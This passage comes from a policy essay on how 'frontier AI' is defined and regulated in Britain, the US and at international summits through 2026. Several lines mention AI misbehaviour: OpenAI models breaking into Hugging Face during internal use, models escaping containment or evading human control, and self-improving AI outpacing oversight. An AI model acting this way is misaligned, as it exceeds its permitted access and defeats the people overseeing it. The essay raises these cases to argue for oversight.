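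Chinese state media use the rivalry to defend openness. Xinhua accused Western companies of creating an "oligopoly" that keeps the benefits of AI from poorer countries. The complaint resembles Jeremy Howard's 2023 objection to frontier licensing, though it also promotes Chinese companies' products.

### Is the category still useful?

K3's success on The Last Ones is the best evidence that the category is obsolete, although K3 could not do everything that the leading models could. If everyone can download a model with a dangerous ability three months after that ability first appears, there may seem little point in supervising the company that had it first. But the leading models have since improved. By December, two of OpenAI's models were taking over AISI's hardest network in every run they completed, and nobody has shown an open-weight model doing that.

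The category can therefore still give people a few months' warning, and how useful that is depends on what they do with it. Software companies may be able to fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it. Legislatures are also too slow to wait for the warning before starting work. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and takes effect 19 months later, in January 2027. By then, open-weight models will probably have overtaken the best closed models from the day it passed. Governments would have more time to act if developers had to report dangerous abilities when they first found them, before release.

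The delay might also grow. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying the outputs of American models, as the House report maintains, an American company could lengthen the delay by limiting access to its best model. American restrictions on computing may also slow Chinese developers. EconoTimes reported in November that these restrictions could push Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

The decision to publish a model's weights should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards and on how well people can defend themselves against it. Its rank among other models is the wrong basis, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones overtake it. Rank is still useful for deciding which models to test first, because new dangers are most likely to appear in the most capable ones.

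Existing laws don't consistently define frontier models by either rank or ability. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual formula its pre-training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of data or reinforcement learning, K3.1 Pro is not a frontier model under California law, even though it is one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It probably does exceed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's. California's strictest rules also depend on revenue, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was about a fifth of the amount required.

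A limit based on ability would cover these models, but governments would first have to agree on where to set it. It would also have to apply in China, because neither California nor the EU can easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. The Chinese government also has reason to consider a limit, since criminals could use the same models against Chinese networks. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts said stricter Chinese rules might be imminent.

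## Britain and the international summits after 2024

A worldwide limit on dangerous open-weight models would need agreement between governments, and the summits that began at Bletchley were an obvious place to seek it. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers said they would work on common thresholds for severe risk and hoped to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France.

### Paris turns to "action"

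France called its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave it a much broader agenda, with a good deal of attention to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would try to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories supported wider access to the technology, competitive markets, good jobs and lower environmental costs. They praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, but set no thresholds and did not single out any class of models.

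Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the EU and the African Union. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, and did not deal well enough with national security. The security objection is consistent with Britain's priorities at Bletchley, where weapons and cyberattacks were central. Refusing also aligned Britain with the new Trump administration, though Downing Street denied that this was the reason.

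### The institute changes its name

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

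The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI. The official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. The government was starting a commercial partnership with a company whose models its institute tests.

The clearest loss was work on bias and freedom of speech, which Computing reported the institute would drop. In 2023 the government had planned for the institute to test models for biased outputs and effects on democracy. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's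 science laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security flaws and are risky to use in defence.

When the government announced the new name, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start", as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports. He had a point about testing dangerous capabilities, since the director of GCHQ was an adviser to his original taskforce. But the critics were right that the institute's remit had narrowed.

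Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, although the word "security" might suggest only human attackers. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would test models "open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute has continued this work, and in 2026 it tested whether GPT-6 Astra goes beyond its instructions.

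The AI Security Institute still has no statutory power, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government disbanded the science and technology department, as Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

The word "frontier" had been missing from the institute's name since 2023, but officials kept using it. The institute's official mission refers to "advanced AI", yet it called its December 2025 survey the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned in an October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that "frontier AI agents" could increasingly act on their own. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) refers to "frontier AI models" without defining them. A British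 law on these models would have needed a definition, although a loose term does little harm in a speech or a research report.

### The bill on the most powerful models

Labour promised such a law before winning the July 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not include a specific bill. In November Kyle said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

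In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said the government had described the scope of its planned AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The White House had limited its 2023 commitments in much the same way. The witness objected that a bill this narrow would do little about systems like ChatGPT, and that the consultation on it was late.

The government kept delaying the bill. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered copyright, which would push it into the next parliamentary session. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker thought the delay was bad for businesses, which had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be.

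Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a very different law in September 2026, after an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses systems that need not be frontier models, including software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

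The committee therefore wanted to grade AI by risk, ban some uses, require approval in advance for others and create a single regulator. This is closer to the EU's AI Act than to Labour's promise. But the committee agreed with supporters of frontier rules that developers should carry more of the responsibility. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British law applies mainly when someone puts an AI system to use, and regulators can't test a system before its release or block it.

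Other legislators wanted a narrower but much stricter law. The day after the committee's report came out, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, who had proposed the ban, also chaired the human rights committee. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

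Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at Labour's autumn conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

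Narayan's copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, said the minister was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but it can lawfully train on material it has licensed. Copyright law is also little help against models trained abroad, and the frontier models that British people use come from other countries. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

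On 19 October the government took a different route to binding rules by proposing an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that detailed rules would follow later. Smith (2026) opposes the amendment in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions.

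According to Smith, a developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Coverage would depend on whether an essential service relied on the model rather than on how capable it was, so an old open-weight model running in a power company could be covered, and the most capable model in the world might not be if no essential service used it. Britain's first binding powers over AI developers may therefore not depend on "frontier AI", the category it did more than any other government to make official.

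Smith's main objection is that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them. She cites research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Companies did this before the new powers existed, so the figures show that they sometimes hold models back from smaller markets, but not how much more often they would do so under this law.

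The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' committees. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that common international principles should come before an AI bill. He accepted that the cyber bill did not deal with all the problems AI raises. More than two years after the King's Speech, the government had no timetable for the law it had promised.

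### From New Delhi to the "Manchester Compact"

The approach Burnham prefers relies heavily on international agreements, and the recent ones have been weak. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing, training for workers and scientific cooperation. Like the Paris statement, it did not treat the most capable models separately.

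At the New Delhi summit, companies made voluntary "frontier AI" commitments to share anonymised information about how people use AI, so that governments could better understand its effects on jobs, and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments are useful, but they have little to do with the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments. The participants also included Indian developers such as Sarvam, whose models were well behind the leading ones, so the "frontier" label was closer to praise than to a description of the most advanced models.

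Some people still wanted the summits to discuss the dangers of AI. Philip Hunt, a Labour peer, used the occasion to argue in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead a pause in developing the most advanced models.

Safety returned to the title of an international agreement on 9 November 2026, with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Meta or Google, the developer of Gemini.

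AI had not been a priority for Burnham before he took office, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. By September he was planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global deal on AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. At that time, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory steps before release, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

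On 30 November Burnham gave the deal a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles:

1. People can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

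In the exchange, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He also read from a letter the AI Security Institute had just sent him. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute called this highly uncertain. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

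The agreements and proposals since Bletchley differ a good deal in which models they single out:

| Text | Models it singles out |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, plus narrow AI that could cause harm |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | "Frontier AI", but with some participants well behind the leaders |
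| Paris Call, 2026 | No common risk limit to decide which models need outside testing |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed in 2026 | The principles cover AI generally; the main worry is AI that could improve itself |

Worry about self-improvement could lead governments to choose which models to regulate by how companies use them internally, rather than by their rank or training compute. This would cover models that companies never release. It would also require companies to tell outsiders how they do their research, which is probably why the second and third principles matter most.

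The fourth principle may be the hardest to agree on. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Developers that publish their models' weights can't do that, and several leading companies in China, a G20 member, publish theirs. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Enikos' Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also reports reservations in Washington, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before then.

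## Washington drops the category and returns to it, 2025 to 2026

Any deal like the one Burnham wants would need the United States to take part, because most of the leading developers are based there. American policy on frontier models has changed direction twice since January 2025. President Trump cancelled the reporting duty for the most powerful models at the start of his second term, and his administration then tried to stop states from regulating them. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a new federal class, the "covered frontier model".

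### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to tell the government about their plans to train "dual-use foundation models". Three days later he signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directing agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

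The government kept its AI testing institute, however. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to restrict companies. CAISI continued to test models that American companies volunteered, and later became the government's main source of evidence on Chinese models.

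The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the term, recommending that CAISI evaluate "frontier AI systems" for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in partnership with their developers. The administration still thought the most capable models might be dangerous, but it no longer required their developers to report anything.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that went well beyond the old reporting duty. It would have required developers to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before putting it on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress did not pass the bill.

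### The campaign against state laws

With no federal rules for frontier models, the states' laws mattered more, and the administration and its allies tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an Institute for Law & AI article, that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

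In December 2025 Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

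CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this period with 2023, when OpenAI called for licences for powerful frontier models. By late 2025 the federal government was opposing state laws that required far less than a licence.

### Mythos and the shelved draft

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its skill at cyberattacks alarmed people who had paid little attention to earlier warnings. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" among senior officials, who had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months but now discussed balancing innovation with safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

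The White House drafted an order in May and shelved it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with others, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials involved, as the lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both versions described the scheme as voluntary and ruled out a licence requirement, so neither went as far as the talk of an FDA for AI had suggested.

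### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, whose text is in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and choose the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials.
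3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer than a month.

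This definition uses "frontier" in its risk sense but covers only one risk, hacking. Biden's definition had also covered weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human control. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would have counted under Biden's order but would not count under Trump's. An efficient model could qualify under Trump's order however little compute it took to train. The threshold is secret, so a developer cannot check whether its model meets it without asking the government.

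The NSA's role and the fixed period for review were new. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, which overlooks CAISI's work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, saw some continuity with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, when companies also agreed to have their models tested before release.

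### The unpublished framework

The agencies had finished the framework's details by 3 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and that the White House had no plans to publish them. The June order made the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework as a whole. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

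People briefed on the meetings told Axios that under the framework a covered frontier model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop* (2026)). The order's only test had been how capable a model was at cyber tasks. The framework apparently also defined "frontier" relative to other models, so a dangerous model might no longer be covered once better ones overtook it.

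Leaving out open models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is most useful for the models that the framework excludes. The administration had reasons to leave them out, because the 2025 Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models and a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an early look at its next one. But a voluntary review would not have stopped American developers from publishing their models.

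Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who the trusted partners are or how the government will choose them.

Smaller and open-source developers worried that a few large companies were shaping the rules, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They had some grounds for this, since Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the framework, which their smaller competitors could not read. Those three companies are also the most likely to have to follow the rules, and nobody has shown that their comments made the rules worse for the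 public. But if the framework stays secret, an outsider would have great difficulty finding out whether they did.

### How voluntary is it?

Fortune reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology wrote six days later that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. Both accounts may be right, since the companies could have agreed at the meeting without announcing it.

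On paper, a company can refuse without penalty. Levi and colleagues warned that a refusal could still put it at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. These disadvantages matter, but a rich company could withstand them.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Governments normally use such controls to keep goods such as weapons parts out of other countries. Bullock explained that because anyone could sign up for the chatbot, Anthropic had little choice but to withdraw the model from everyone. He called the result a "de facto licensing regime". He took no position on whether the security flaw behind the decision justified it, but he objected that the government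 had improvised with powers written for other purposes and had given the company no due process. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2.

The order's disclaimer did not rule this out. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but export controls come from other laws, which the disclaimer does not affect. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore has to consider what the government might do to it under those laws.

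By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a Senate proposal to require a licence before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The public evidence for this is limited, because the framework is secret and Fable 5 is the only known case of a forced withdrawal. But that case makes the word "voluntary" misleading for the few companies whose models are likely to qualify. The scheme does not cover developers of open models.

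### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official word

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order's purpose is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. AI companies signed an accord the same day.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No state has moved as fast, since the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. The deadline is also further evidence about how voluntary federal policy is, because Congress has passed no law requiring an audit.

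Even after a president's renaming put "superintelligence" into official use, the SI Force addressed its deadline to *frontier* developers. It needed a name for a few companies, and "Super Intelligence" now referred to the whole field, presumably including a program that sorts a federal agency's mail. This suggests that "frontier AI" was more than a polite substitute for "superintelligence". If people had needed "frontier" only because the older word sounded like science fiction, they could have dropped it after the renaming.

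This shows that "frontier" has a use of its own in 2026, but it is weaker evidence of why people chose the word in 2023. Researchers had used "superintelligence" to warn about machines that people might not be able to control, whereas Trump used it to celebrate an American industry, and a word can be embarrassing as a warning without being embarrassing as praise.

Under the new usage, members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence in the older sense have to explain that they are not trying to ban what federal agencies now call by nearly the same name. But an executive order does not change existing statutes, and members of Congress have kept the term "artificial intelligence," which appears in the full title of the bill that three representatives outlined in November.

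### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Meanwhile, Congress had begun writing its own rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

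The draft borrowed much of its wording on transparency from SB 53 and added federal powers that no state has. Bullock thought the most valuable was the power to write detailed regulations. He argued that a company can satisfy SB 53 with a framework that has little substance, citing xAI's as an example. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these frameworks. It could also have licensed the auditors, who might otherwise compete to be the most lenient because the companies they audit pay them.

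In return, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock opposed the bill as written because courts would probably apply that phrase to much more than the three state frontier laws. He would have accepted replacing only those three laws with a federal version.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, came much closer to such a swap. It would have overridden only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The narrow category was useful here because it protected state laws on matters such as hiring software and children's safety, whereas critics of the term usually worry about what rules for frontier models leave out.

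The July bill has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo yearly audits |
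| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess how well the company controls its risks |

Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models, but they apply only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. As in California, a laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

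The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the new official in charge raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The drafters seem to have expected, as many people did, that training runs would keep growing and harmless models would cross the threshold. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations. Under the July text, those models would fall outside the company's required framework, and only a new act of Congress could bring them in.

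The FRONTIER Act improves on SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It would require a report of any theft of a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control", even if nobody was hurt. The hack of Hugging Face would probably have met that test if the models involved were above the threshold.

### Who could block a release

Members of Congress had put forward three proposals by early December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day (Targeted News Service). Maloy is the only Republican among these sponsors.

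All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

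| | Whom or what it covers | Who tests the models | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for big spenders | Licensed independent organisations | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
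| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent organisations | The regulator, since no model can come out without its approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Testing is not the main safeguard | The ban itself would rule out release |

The bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act lets a company release its model unless the commerce secretary steps in, while the MONITOR Act makes it wait until the regulator agrees. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under the first bill and delay harmless ones under the second.

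Under the emergency power in the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

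This would also have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It looks like a response to the Fable 5 episode, in which Anthropic had no hearing, but it might not have changed the outcome. The government could have argued that the flaw in Fable 5 was an ordinary security problem, not a catastrophic risk, and used export controls as before.

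The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most to do. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capability or the resources used to build them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

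Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after signing, although the emergency power would be available almost immediately. If Trump signed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until July 2028. The delay would give officials time to hire evaluators and write standards, but several generations of models may come out in the meantime.

All three bills also depend on the Commerce Department being willing to use its powers. Bullock noted in July that Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought a law would be worth having, because the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state and would need years to build a capable regulator. A later secretary could use powers that Lutnick had ignored.

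### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would assess a developer's models, but the evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department's judgement. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden the state frontier laws, and it gave the department no power to set safety standards later.

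Hashim also credited the draft with improvements over FRONTIER, including rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The July FRONTIER bill already offered a hearing and an appeal to the courts while letting the government act without waiting for a judge, though a company that had lost a product to a sudden export order had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

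This is better evidence of industry pressure than most of what critics had in 2023, because it is a company's own text rather than a guess about its motives. It fits better with the fear that companies want weak rules than with the fear that they want strict rules to shut out competitors, because evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap for everyone, including start-ups.

### A ban defined by traits

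Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The other three bills instead assume that companies will keep building more capable models and that someone should check them.

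A list of traits would still cover a system that took little compute to train or that others had overtaken. But a company needs to know before training whether it is about to break the law, so it would have to predict the model's traits, a problem that Anderljung and colleagues could not solve in 2023. A broad list might also cover models already on sale. *Reason* magazine claimed in the title of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

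*Reason* also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That would be easier to apply, because a company knows whether it has automated its research, even if it can't predict the results. The ban would also resemble the power over automated research in the SAFE AI Act. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
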